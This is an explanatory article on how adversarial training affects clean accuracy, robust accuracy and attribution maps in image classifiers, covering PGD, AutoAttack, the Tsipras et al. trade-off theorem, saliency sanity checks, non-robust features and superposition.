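# How adversarial training changes clean accuracy and feature attribution in neural classifiers

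## Adversarial training, clean accuracy and attribution maps

Adversarial training fits a classifier to inputs altered on purpose to make it err, so that it learns to resist such alterations. Researchers apply it mostly to neural networks that recognise images. An ordinary network can be very accurate on photographs and still give a confident wrong answer after a change too small for a person to notice. Adversarial training reduces that weakness, but *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) found that it also tends to lower accuracy on unaltered images and to change the maps that show which pixels a prediction depended on.

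An image classifier is a function from pixel values to scores. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the input x is a list of 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. The network computes a score z_k, or logit, for each class k and predicts the class with the highest score. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities p_k that add up to 1. The loss measures how badly the network did on one image, and for classifiers it is normally the cross-entropy, L(θ, x, y) = −log p_y, where y is the correct class and θ stands for all the network's weights. This loss is near zero when the network gives the correct class a probability near 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. Standard training lowers the average loss on unaltered images. For each batch of images, it computes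 the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction.

One can also hold the weights fixed and differentiate the loss with respect to the pixels. This gradient shows how to change the image to increase the loss, and a search that follows it leads to adversarial examples. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example relative to an image x that the classifier correctly puts in class c. It is an image z with valid pixel values that lies within a distance ε (the budget) of x and that the classifier puts in another class.

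A budget has to specify how distance is measured. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest change to any single value, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image move at once, each by up to 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest, or about 3% of the range. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Croce and Hein test CIFAR-10 networks at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. An attacker can use that budget to move every value by a little over two steps, or to move a single value by half its range, which is far more than an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows. A change that uses the full 8/255 everywhere has a Euclidean length of about 1.7, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. Neither norm is a good measure of what people notice, since a slight rotation of a photograph looks harmless but changes many pixel values a great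 deal. Tsipras and colleagues say that the right choice of allowed changes depends on the domain.

### The objective and one training step

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim of adversarial training as two nested problems:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

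The inner problem is to find, for one image and fixed weights, the perturbation δ within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer problem is to choose weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average over images and labels. When the budget ε is 0, the formula reduces to standard training. If the inner maximum were small for an image, no allowed perturbation could fool the network on that image. But the loss of a deep network has many separate peaks as a function of the pixels, and nobody can compute the highest one directly, so training approximates it with a search.

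The usual search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. (The name comes from minimisation; here the steps go uphill.) It begins by adding a random amount within the budget to every pixel value, which gives the search a different starting point each time the image comes round. It then repeats

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\right)$$

where α is the step size. The sign function throws away the size of each derivative and keeps its direction, so every value moves by exactly α towards higher loss. The projection Π then brings back any value that has strayed outside the budget. For an ℓ∞ budget this is simple clipping.

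On CIFAR-10 Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8, on the scale from 0 to 255. Suppose that a pixel value is 100 and the random start puts it at 103. If the derivative stays positive, the value goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108, and there it stays. After the seventh step the altered image x_adv, still with its original label, enters an ordinary weight update:

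$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x_{adv}, y)$$

with η as the learning rate. For an ℓ2 budget only the geometry changes. The step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks a perturbation that is too long until its length is ε. Each search step costs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so seven of them make training about eight times as expensive as the standard kind.

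Updating the weights at the altered image might not lower the worst-case loss, because the worst perturbation shifts when the weights do. By Danskin's theorem, a classical result, the update goes in the right direction if the loss is continuously differentiable and the search has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds in practice, because real networks contain ReLU units, which output max(0, input) and so have a kink at zero, and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on experimental evidence that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training. They also started the search from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, though rare, higher peaks that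 gradients do not lead to could still exist.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes less computation than PGD but is less effective for adversarial training. It perturbs an image in a single step, to x + ε sgn(∇_x L). When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM images with large ε, the networks learned to classify that narrow set of images well but had no resistance to PGD. Network size also mattered. Some small networks that could learn the task with standard training assigned every image to the same class under PGD training.

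### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy, which many papers call standard or natural accuracy, is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under a stated attack with a stated budget. Ideally, robust accuracy would count only images for which no adversarial example exists within that budget. But an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the ideal one, and a stronger attack can only lower it.

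The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network varied widely with the attack used to test it. It was 87.3% on clean images and, with ε = 8, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. When the attackers could not use the network's own gradients and constructed their images on a copy trained in the standard way, accuracy was 86.0%. That result alone would suggest that the network was nearly immune to attack.

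PGD itself can mislead in this way, and Croce and Hein traced the failures to several causes. PGD uses a fixed step size, so the outcome depends heavily on a number the tester must choose. The cross-entropy loss also causes failures. When a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant has this effect without changing any predictions, so a network can look robust just because its logits are large. In one case, a gradient attack on the cross-entropy left a network with 79.67% accuracy, close to its clean accuracy of 81.30%, while other attacks reduced it to about 40%. Finally, most papers had relied on PGD or weaker variants of it, so they could miss the weaknesses of a defence that happened to block that kind of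 search.

Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks and counts an image as lost if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that halve their own step size when progress stalls. One of these climbs the cross-entropy and the other a new loss, the difference of logits ratio:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{m - z_y}{a - b}$$

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, m is the highest logit among the wrong classes, and a and b are the highest and third-highest logits overall. Rescaling all logits multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so a defence can't weaken the attack by making the logits large. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets particular wrong classes in turn. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the class. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that help. It uses no gradients, so a defence can't stop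 it by hiding or flattening the gradient.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from published defence papers, excluding those with a random component. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for 8. One CIFAR-10 defence fell from 66.9% to 26.93%, and one for MNIST handwritten digits fell from 64.25% to zero. Networks trained by PGD had comparatively small drops. The published network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.14% in this test, and its robust accuracy fell from the reported 47.04% to 44.04%.

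Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences and did not claim that it was the strongest attack. Testers have nothing to tune, which makes it practical for comparing results between laboratories. The public leaderboard RobustBench adopted it, and by the time of *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) it listed AutoAttack scores for more than 120 defended networks. It also lists the best known figure from any attack, which is a sensible precaution because an attack can only give an upper bound on a network's robust accuracy.

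### Three groups of attribution methods

An attribution map scores how much each input feature contributed to one prediction. When drawn over an image, it is also called a saliency map. In *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022) group attribution methods for convolutional networks, the usual architecture for images, by whether they use gradients, activations inside the network, or the effect of perturbing the image.

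The simplest gradient-based map is the input gradient,

$$A(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

where S_c is the score for class c. For a linear classifier S(x) = w·x it returns the weights w, which is as good an account of the prediction's sensitivity as one could ask for. For a deep network it holds only in a small neighbourhood of x, and the maps are often noisy. Some researchers differentiate the loss instead of the class score. That version of the map is the quantity PGD follows, so adversarial training acts directly on what the map displays.

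Gradients also miss features that have already had their full effect. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, give a one-line example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat beyond that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the output would be 0 instead of 1 without the input. Integrated gradients deal with this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′, often an all-black image, to the actual input:

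$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so its average is one half. Multiplying by x − x′ = 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the rise in the output. In general, the attributions over all features add up to S_c(x) − S_c(x′). They still depend heavily on the baseline. A pixel that equals its baseline value gets zero attribution whatever its role, so a black baseline gives every black pixel zero attribution.

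To reduce the noise, SmoothGrad averages the maps of many copies of the image, each with different random noise added. SHAP is based on the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a team's winnings by averaging what each player adds over every order in which the players could join. With pixels as the players, there are far too many combinations to compute, so SHAP samples them. Nourelahi and colleagues, who count SHAP among the gradient-based methods, used 200 samples per image for SHAP and 50 for integrated gradients. Shapley methods also need a rule for representing missing features, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, consider often the most consequential choice in these methods.

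Several attribution methods related to the gradient change how the signal travels back through the network. Guided Backpropagation sets negative signals to zero at each ReLU, which gives sharp maps. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the class score among the units of the layer below in proportion to their contributions, then repeats this layer by layer down to the pixels. DeepLIFT works similarly, but with differences from a baseline.

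Activation-based methods build their maps from the last convolutional layer, where each channel is a coarse grid of responses to some pattern in the image. Class activation mapping (CAM) sums the channels, weighting each by its connection to the class in the final layer. It works only if the network averages each channel over the whole grid just before that layer. Grad-CAM removes this restriction by weighting each channel by the average gradient of the class score over that channel's grid. It then sums the weighted channels and sets negative totals to zero. Because the grid is coarse, both methods produce smooth patches and cannot pick out single pixels.

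Perturbation-based methods alter the image and measure how the class score changes. LIME divides the image into small regions, blanks out random sets of them and estimates each region's contribution from the resulting scores. RISE covers the image with many random masks and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the class score high. Both use only the network's outputs, but they must run the network many times per image. Meaningful Perturbation uses gradients to search for the smallest blurred area that lowers the class score. Extremal Perturbation is a later version that depends less on its settings.

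The choice of attribution method strongly affects the resulting map. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, which found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey argue that every method makes assumptions and that a map has meaning only together with its baseline, path or masking rule. Adversarial training may change a network's maps under one method but not under another.

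### Plausible maps and faithful maps

Researchers judge attribution maps by several properties. They check whether a map resembles the image, with recognisable outlines instead of scattered dots, and whether it is sparse, with its weight on few features. They also check whether the weight lies on the labelled object, though Nourelahi and colleagues point out that this assumes the network relies on evidence from the object and not the background. Faithfulness is the degree to which a map marks the features the classifier actually uses. The usual tests remove or restore the highest-scoring pixels and record how the prediction changes, but images with missing pixels are unlike the training images. Stability is how little the map changes when the input changes slightly.

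An attribution map may contain no information about the network even if it follows the outline of a bird and so looks plausible to someone who already knows the picture shows one. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) illustrated this with an edge detector, which involves no training and no classifier. Its output looked strikingly like several published kinds of saliency map.

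Adebayo and colleagues' main test checks whether attribution maps change when a network loses what it has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output end, until all the weights were random, and compared the new map with the original after each stage. They did this with an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and with smaller networks trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. The input gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, and from its combination with Grad-CAM, did not change no matter how many layers were randomised. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained networks until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them, with test accuracy at chance. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of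 a digit as relevant, even though the network had learned nothing about digits.

Integrated gradients gave a mixed result, which matters for judging maps by eye. After several blocks of the network had been randomized, the bird was still visible in the map. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high when the comparison ignored signs, but dropped to zero almost immediately when it kept them. The bird stayed visible because each attribution contains the factor x − x′, so with a black baseline the image appears in the map whatever the gradients are. Adebayo and colleagues also showed that architecture alone can produce edges in a map. In a network with a single layer of 3-by-3 filters, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. Even if the filters are random, that pattern is uniform across flat regions and different along edges.

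Critics have accepted that an explanation should depend on the network, but they dispute what failing the test proves. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that MNIST images contain nothing but a digit, so a correct map highlights the digit and a random network's map may do the same. The similarity between the maps then reflects the task. They built tasks in which the correct map is known and differs from the obvious one. In one task, they placed two ImageNet pictures side by side, with only one determining the label, and trained a network to about 77% accuracy. Guided Backpropagation marked only the relevant picture for the trained network, but both pictures for an untrained one. Their evidence consists mostly of example maps, but it shows that training can change the method's maps.

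In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raise a more serious problem with ranking methods by this test. The similarity measure commonly used in the test contains the covariance between the maps before and after randomisation, which is zero for pure random noise. Noise therefore gets nearly the best possible score while explaining nothing, and noisy gradient maps benefit in the same way. When Binder and colleagues measured faithfulness by covering parts of the image with blurred patches, Guided Backpropagation and several forms of LRP did clearly better than the input gradient and integrated gradients, whereas the randomisation test ranked them in the opposite order. They add that randomising only the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake or grass, no network built on top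 of them can respond to it either, so a faithful map should leave that patch blank both before and after randomisation.

The test is still useful as one check among others. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it that way on the last three layers of an image network and finds that the maps of one LRP variant barely change, with a rank correlation of about 1.00. By Binder and colleagues' argument, this correlation alone cannot show whether the method is insensitive to the weights or whether the unchanged lower layers had already determined most of the pattern.

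## A data model in which robustness lowers clean accuracy

Adversarial training may lower clean accuracy because it stops a classifier from using features that help predict the label but are easy for an attacker to change. Tsipras and colleagues formalized this explanation with an artificial classification problem simple enough to solve on paper.

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has d + 1 features:

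$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

The strong feature, x₁, agrees with the label most of the time. The other d features are weak. Each is drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and mean ηy, which is shifted only slightly towards the label.

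With d = 10,000, η = 0.03 and p = 0.95, the sign of a single weak feature gives the right label 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 weak features divides the noise by √d = 100, so the average has a standard deviation of 0.01 around a mean of 0.03y. It has the wrong sign only when the noise exceeds three standard deviations, so it gives the right label about 99.9% of the time. The strong feature alone is right 95% of the time, so the average is the better choice if only clean accuracy matters.

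An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.06, which is 2η, can subtract 0.06y from every weak feature. This moves each feature's mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, which is its mean for the opposite class. A classifier that averages the weak features is then right only about 0.1% of the time, even though each feature has moved by just 6% of its standard deviation. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, and a change of 0.06 cannot flip its sign, so a classifier that uses it alone has 95% accuracy, both clean and robust.

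At a budget of ε = 0.01, the average is still right 97.7% of the time under attack and beats the strong feature on both clean and robust accuracy. Choosing the more robust of these two classifiers lowers clean accuracy only when the budget exceeds about 0.014.

### The two theorems

One might hope that a cleverer classifier could combine the strong and weak features and do well on both measures. Theorem 2.1 of Tsipras and colleagues rules this out for any classifier whatsoever. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy against an ℓ∞ attacker with ε ≥ 2η is at most

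$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

The proof uses the attacker's ability to make the weak features look as if they came from the other class. A clean input is *conflicting* if its strong feature disagrees with its label, and therefore with the sign its weak features tend to have. Conflicting inputs make up a share 1 − p of the clean data. If the attacker shifts the weak features of an ordinary input with label +1 and x₁ = +1, that input has the same distribution as a clean conflicting input with label −1. To classify the attacked input correctly, the classifier must predict +1, which is wrong for the clean conflicting input.

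The attacker can create this conflict in a share p of all inputs. If p is 0.95, 5% of clean inputs are conflicting, and a classifier with 99% clean accuracy errs on at most a fifth of them. Under attack, 95% of inputs look conflicting, and the classifier gets at most a fifth of those right, which is 19% of all inputs. By the same calculation, 96% clean accuracy allows at most 76% robust accuracy. At 95% clean accuracy, the bound is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches it. The bound doesn't depend on the training set, so collecting more examples from this distribution cannot remove the trade-off.

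Theorem 2.2 describes the result of training a soft-margin support vector machine, a linear classifier whose loss penalises inputs that lie on the wrong side of its boundary or too close to it. For η ≥ 4/√d and p ≤ 0.975, standard training gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy at ε ≥ 2η. Training on the adversarial loss instead gives clean and robust accuracy of p, and the robust accuracy holds for any budget below 1. With d = 10,000 the theorem requires η to be at least 0.04, so it doesn't quite cover the example's 0.03, although averaging already fails in the same way at that value.

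The weak features all have the same statistics, so the best classifier weights them equally, and standard training gives their combination at least as much weight as the strong feature. Under attack, each unit of weight on a weak feature adds η on average to the correct class's score, but the attacker subtracts ε. Since ε is larger, the best weight is zero. These weights are also the classifier's input gradient, so the attribution map is spread evenly over thousands of weak features after standard training, but has a single nonzero entry, for the strong feature, after adversarial training.

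### From the model to images

Photographs may not resemble this distribution. People recognise objects despite small perturbations, and there is evidence that the classes in common image collections are further apart than the usual perturbation budgets. The theorem holds because the strong feature is wrong for 5% of inputs and the attacker can rewrite all the remaining evidence, so no classifier can be both robust and more than 95% accurate. If p were 1, the bound would impose no limit, and the strong feature would give perfect clean and robust accuracy. The theorem therefore proves that a conflict can exist, but not that one exists for photographs of cats and ships. It also cannot predict how large a loss to expect on such photographs, because nobody knows what value of p would correspond to them.

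Tsipras and colleagues anticipated the point about people, replying that networks score higher than humans on some benchmarks, possibly by using brittle patterns that humans ignore. They argued that even if a perfect robust classifier exists, current networks may need these patterns to reach their accuracy. This conjecture is reasonable, but it is about the networks and how people train them, and the theorem doesn't support it.

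Their experiments varied the number of training images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and restricted ImageNet, which merges some of ImageNet's animal classes into broad groups such as dogs, birds and insects. With few training images, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. Tsipras and colleagues compare this to data augmentation, the practice of adding altered copies of images to a small training set. A good digit classifier has to ignore small pixel changes anyway, so practice on perturbed digits helps it. They suggest that ignoring such changes matters less for the photographs, where the benefit was weaker. As the training sets grew, the benefit shrank and then reversed, and on the full sets the networks lost more clean accuracy as the training budget rose. The results for CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ budgets were:

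| Budget | Clean accuracy, standard training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, standard training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 92.20% | 89.64% | 0.99% | 69.92% |
| 4/255 | 92.20% | 86.54% | 0.08% | 57.79% |
| 8/255 | 92.20% | 79.57% | 0.00% | 41.93% |

The loss was smaller on full MNIST, where clean accuracy was 99.31% with standard training, 99.36% with adversarial training at ε = 0.1, and 97.37% at ε = 0.3. Tsipras and colleagues also tested whether clean accuracy fell only because the network never saw clean images during training. When they made half of each batch clean, the clean accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network trained at 8/255 rose to 84.72%, but its robust accuracy fell to 37.56%.

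The real example closest to their model is a linear classifier that distinguishes the digit 5 from the digit 7. Each pixel is a feature, and it should help against an ℓ∞ attacker only if its correlation with the label exceeds roughly ε. Adversarial training at ε = 0.2 accordingly put no weight on pixels below this threshold, whereas standard training put weight even on barely correlated pixels. On the training images, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 98.38% to 94.05% and raised robust accuracy from 13.69% to 76.05%. (The printed test accuracies for the adversarially trained classifier, 70.05% clean and 74.65% under attack, cannot both be right, since accuracy under attack cannot exceed clean accuracy.) Tsipras and colleagues then discarded the weakly correlated pixels and used standard training on the rest. Using only a few strongly correlated pixels gave better robustness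 than adversarial training, and adding weaker pixels raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness. On this small task, the choice of features accounts for the trade-off.

Tsipras and colleagues also found that adversarial training changes the gradient maps of deep networks. They plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, only clipping extreme values and rescaling. For networks with standard training, the gradients looked like noise. For adversarially trained networks, they followed edges and other visible parts of the object on all three image datasets. The researchers also ran PGD with a much larger perturbation budget than in training, for example a Euclidean length of 4.7 instead of 0.314 on CIFAR-10. The altered images often looked like real members of another class for adversarially trained networks, but like noisy copies of the original for standard ones. The researchers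 judged all this by eye and called the gradient experiments exploratory. Image-like gradients would be expected if adversarial training removes fragile features, but they could have other causes.

### Training sets that isolate non-robust features

With digits and a linear classifier, one can sort the pixels by correlation and discard some. But a deep network uses features that depend on the whole image, and nobody can list them. So in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested the explanation by constructing new training sets and seeing what networks could learn from them.

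They define a feature as any function f from images to numbers, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For two classes labelled ±1, a feature is useful if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\right] > 0$$

and robustly useful if the expectation stays positive when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation for each input. A useful, non-robust feature passes the clean test and fails under attack. The weak features of the data model fit this description. Before rescaling, each has an expectation of 0.03 on clean inputs and 0.03 − 0.06 = −0.03 under attack.

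The first experiment tried to remove non-robust features from CIFAR-10. For each training image x, Ilyas and colleagues took an unrelated training image and changed its pixels by gradient descent until it produced nearly the same activations as x in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. They gave the new image the label of x. Because the starting image was unrelated to that label, any feature that the adversarially trained network did not use should carry no information about it. They called these images the robust dataset. As a control, they built a non-robust dataset in the same way from a network with standard training. They then gave new networks standard training on each dataset and tested them on ordinary images.

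The new networks took on the character of the networks behind their data. Both had good clean accuracy, but only the one trained on the robust dataset had any real resistance to attack. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment and obtained the following accuracies:

| Training | Clean | ε = 3/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
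| Standard, original images | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial, original images | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |
| Standard, robust dataset | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Standard, non-robust dataset | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |

The attack used 100 steps of PGD, each aimed at a chosen wrong class. This is a much narrower test than AutoAttack, so the robust accuracies are probably too high. Changing only the data raised robust accuracy from 3.7% to 42.2% at a perturbation size of 3/255. At 8/255 almost none of that gain remained, while the adversarially trained network still classified 61.6% of images correctly.

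In the second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues took each training image, chose a target class, and added a small perturbation that made a standard network predict that class. They then labelled the image as the target class. To a person, the new training images look mislabelled, such as a picture of a cat labelled "dog". When they chose the target classes at random, a network trained on these images reached 63.3% accuracy on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images and 87.9% on those of restricted ImageNet, compared with 95.3% and 96.6% for training on the original images.

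In another version, each original class had a fixed target label, so all cats might be labeled "dog". Because the visible class perfectly predicted this wrong label, a network that relied on it would misclassify nearly every test image. Yet the trained networks correctly classified 43.7% of CIFAR-10 test images, where guessing gives 10%, and 64.4% of those from restricted ImageNet. They must have learned something from the perturbations that also occurs in ordinary photographs. Crawford and colleagues replicated the effect on CIFAR-10, with 62.0% accuracy for random targets and 33.4% for fixed ones, though the second figure is lower than the original 43.7%.

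If networks share such features, adversarial examples made for one should also fool another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-target images. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the original network.

They also conclude that as long as a network depends on patterns people cannot interpret, an attribution map that makes sense to people leaves out part of what the network uses. An attribution method that forces maps to look tidy would then hide evidence of those patterns. Getting maps that are both readable and faithful would require changing how the network is trained.

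None of this shows that removing non-robust features must lower clean accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues describe a distribution on which standard training finds an accurate but fragile classifier, while adversarial training finds one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Non-robust features explain why the standard classifier is vulnerable. Whether a classifier can stay accurate without them depends on how well the robust features predict the label by themselves, which the relabelling experiments do not measure.

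### Disputes over the features

The online journal Distill published a set of replies, with an introduction by Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Gabriel Goh wrote two of them. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, he pointed out that a perturbation towards a random class might contain a faint trace of that class's robust features, and he showed that a network could get a small amount of test accuracy from this leakage. Ilyas and colleagues answered that the fixed-target version controls for it, because the robust features in that version point to the wrong label. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) pointed out that the definition of a useful, non-robust feature also admits a mixture of a useful robust feature and a useless fragile one. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this, but noted that a network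 trained on relabelled images could not have done well on ordinary ones if it had only such mixtures to learn from.

Nakkiran's (2019) reply, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, was more damaging to the original paper's title. He constructed adversarial examples that do not depend on any pattern in the data. His attack pushes one network towards the wrong class while keeping a group of identically trained networks on the right one, so the resulting images fool the first network and barely affect the others. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, training on such images gave 11.3% test accuracy with random targets and 7.8% with fixed ones, about the level of guessing. Ilyas and colleagues agreed that their experiments do not rule out such cases, but said their claim requires only that useful non-robust features exist.

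Crawford and colleagues estimated how often ordinary attacks exploit these "bugs" by training four more copies of each network from different random starting weights. They counted a perturbation as exploiting a bug of the original network if it hardly changed the copies' average output. They measured the change on a scale where 1 is the typical difference between clean images of the two classes. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, 51.4% of successful adversarial examples scored below 0.05 when the attack size was 1/255, compared with 0.1% at 8/255. Bugs therefore matter mostly for very small perturbations, and stronger attacks work through patterns that the copies share.

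The same team measured how large a perturbation has to be before it substantially alters the shared patterns. The average was 0.013 in the ℓ∞ norm for standard networks and 0.051 for adversarially trained ones. This fairly directly supports the idea that adversarial training changes which features a network uses. However, the method assumes that whatever fools independently trained copies is a feature of the data. The copies in this study all had the same architecture as the network under attack, so they might instead share a flaw.

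Researchers also disagree about why the robust dataset gives so much less protection than adversarial training. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) took the gap as a sign that robust features alone do not make a network robust. Crawford and colleagues first suspected that the network trained on the robust dataset was still exposed to bugs, but at 8/255 only 6.4% of successful adversarial examples against it scored below 0.05. Its features had instead become fragile again. Crawford and colleagues conclude that the images in the robust dataset still contain non-robust features and that networks learn them under standard training. If so, Ilyas and colleagues did not fully separate the two kinds of features in their first experiment, and their main evidence is the relabelled images.

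### Superposition as a rival cause

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose that adversarial examples arise from how networks store features. A layer with n units has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions. If a network represents each feature as a direction and most features are inactive on most inputs, it can store many more than n features by letting the directions overlap slightly. Interpretability researchers call this superposition. Because of the overlap, activating one feature also slightly activates the features that overlap with it, and an attacker can add up these small effects. If a hundred features each overlap a target feature by 0.05, activating each of them by 0.1 adds 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5 to the target. The attacker can do the same in the next layer.

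Gorton and Lewis tested this first on toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and try to reconstruct them. They varied how often each feature was active, since rarer features lead to more superposition, and attacked each network with a perturbation a tenth as long as the average input. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, except for one dip in vulnerability where pairs of features shared a dimension and pointed in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced the number of features stored per dimension. In one pair of networks they compared closely, the average overlap between features was about twice as large without adversarial training.

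Gorton and Lewis had only indirect evidence for real networks, because they could not change superposition in one and watch the effect on robustness. They took versions of ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, that other researchers had trained on ImageNet at ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. They fitted sparse autoencoders to them, which reconstruct a layer's activations from a small number of features at a time. The reconstructions were more accurate for the more robust networks, as expected if fewer features overlapped. In the last stage, PGD images activated 351 of the autoencoder's features on average, compared with 126 for clean images. Gorton and Lewis say they know of no reason other than less overlap why robust networks should be easier to reconstruct, but one possibility is that the activations of robust networks vary in fewer ways.

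This account explains the loss of clean accuracy differently from the data model. Superposition lets a network act like a much larger one, so reducing it lowers the network's capacity and therefore its accuracy. The limit would then come from the network rather than the images, and a large enough network might keep its accuracy. In the data model, the bound applies to networks of every size. Gorton and Lewis also propose that adversarial perturbations activate interfering combinations of useful features, which would explain why a network trained on them in the relabelling experiment still learns something that applies to clean images. This is compatible with the numbers Ilyas and colleagues found, but Gorton and Lewis did not repeat the experiment while varying superposition. The two accounts could also both be true, since a useful feature may be fragile because of how the network stores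 it.

### Sparing some features during training

If adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by removing useful features, protecting some of them should recover part of the loss. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, put this into practice with a method they call SIP-AT. It marks some pixels of each training image as important and removes the perturbation from them:

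$$\delta' = \delta \cdot (1 - M(x))$$

M(x) is 1 for marked pixels and 0 elsewhere. The marks can come from a person who outlines the object or from an input gradient. For the gradient version, Redgrave and Czajka take an adversarially trained network and mark the smallest set of pixel values that accounts for half of the gradient's total magnitude. The protection applies only during training. They tested the trained networks with AutoAttack, which could change every pixel.

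They trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and repeated each experiment five times. Some of their average results are below. "Ordinary" means adversarial training with PGD on all pixels, and CUB-200 is a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species.

| Dataset and network | Training | Clean | ε = 1/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 74.39% | 68.33% | 28.40% |
| | SIP-AT, gradient marks | 82.34% | 77.69% | 35.10% |
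| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34 | Ordinary | 83.85% | 80.07% | 45.52% |
| | SIP-AT, gradient marks | 86.07% | 81.26% | 36.50% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34 | Ordinary | 57.39% | 50.67% | 17.23% |
| | SIP-AT, gradient marks | 63.93% | 55.03% | 13.00% |
| CUB-200, ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 34.63% | 27.79% | 4.59% |
| | SIP-AT, human marks | 52.28% | 42.65% | 5.04% |
| | SIP-AT, gradient marks | 57.21% | 43.97% | 1.64% |

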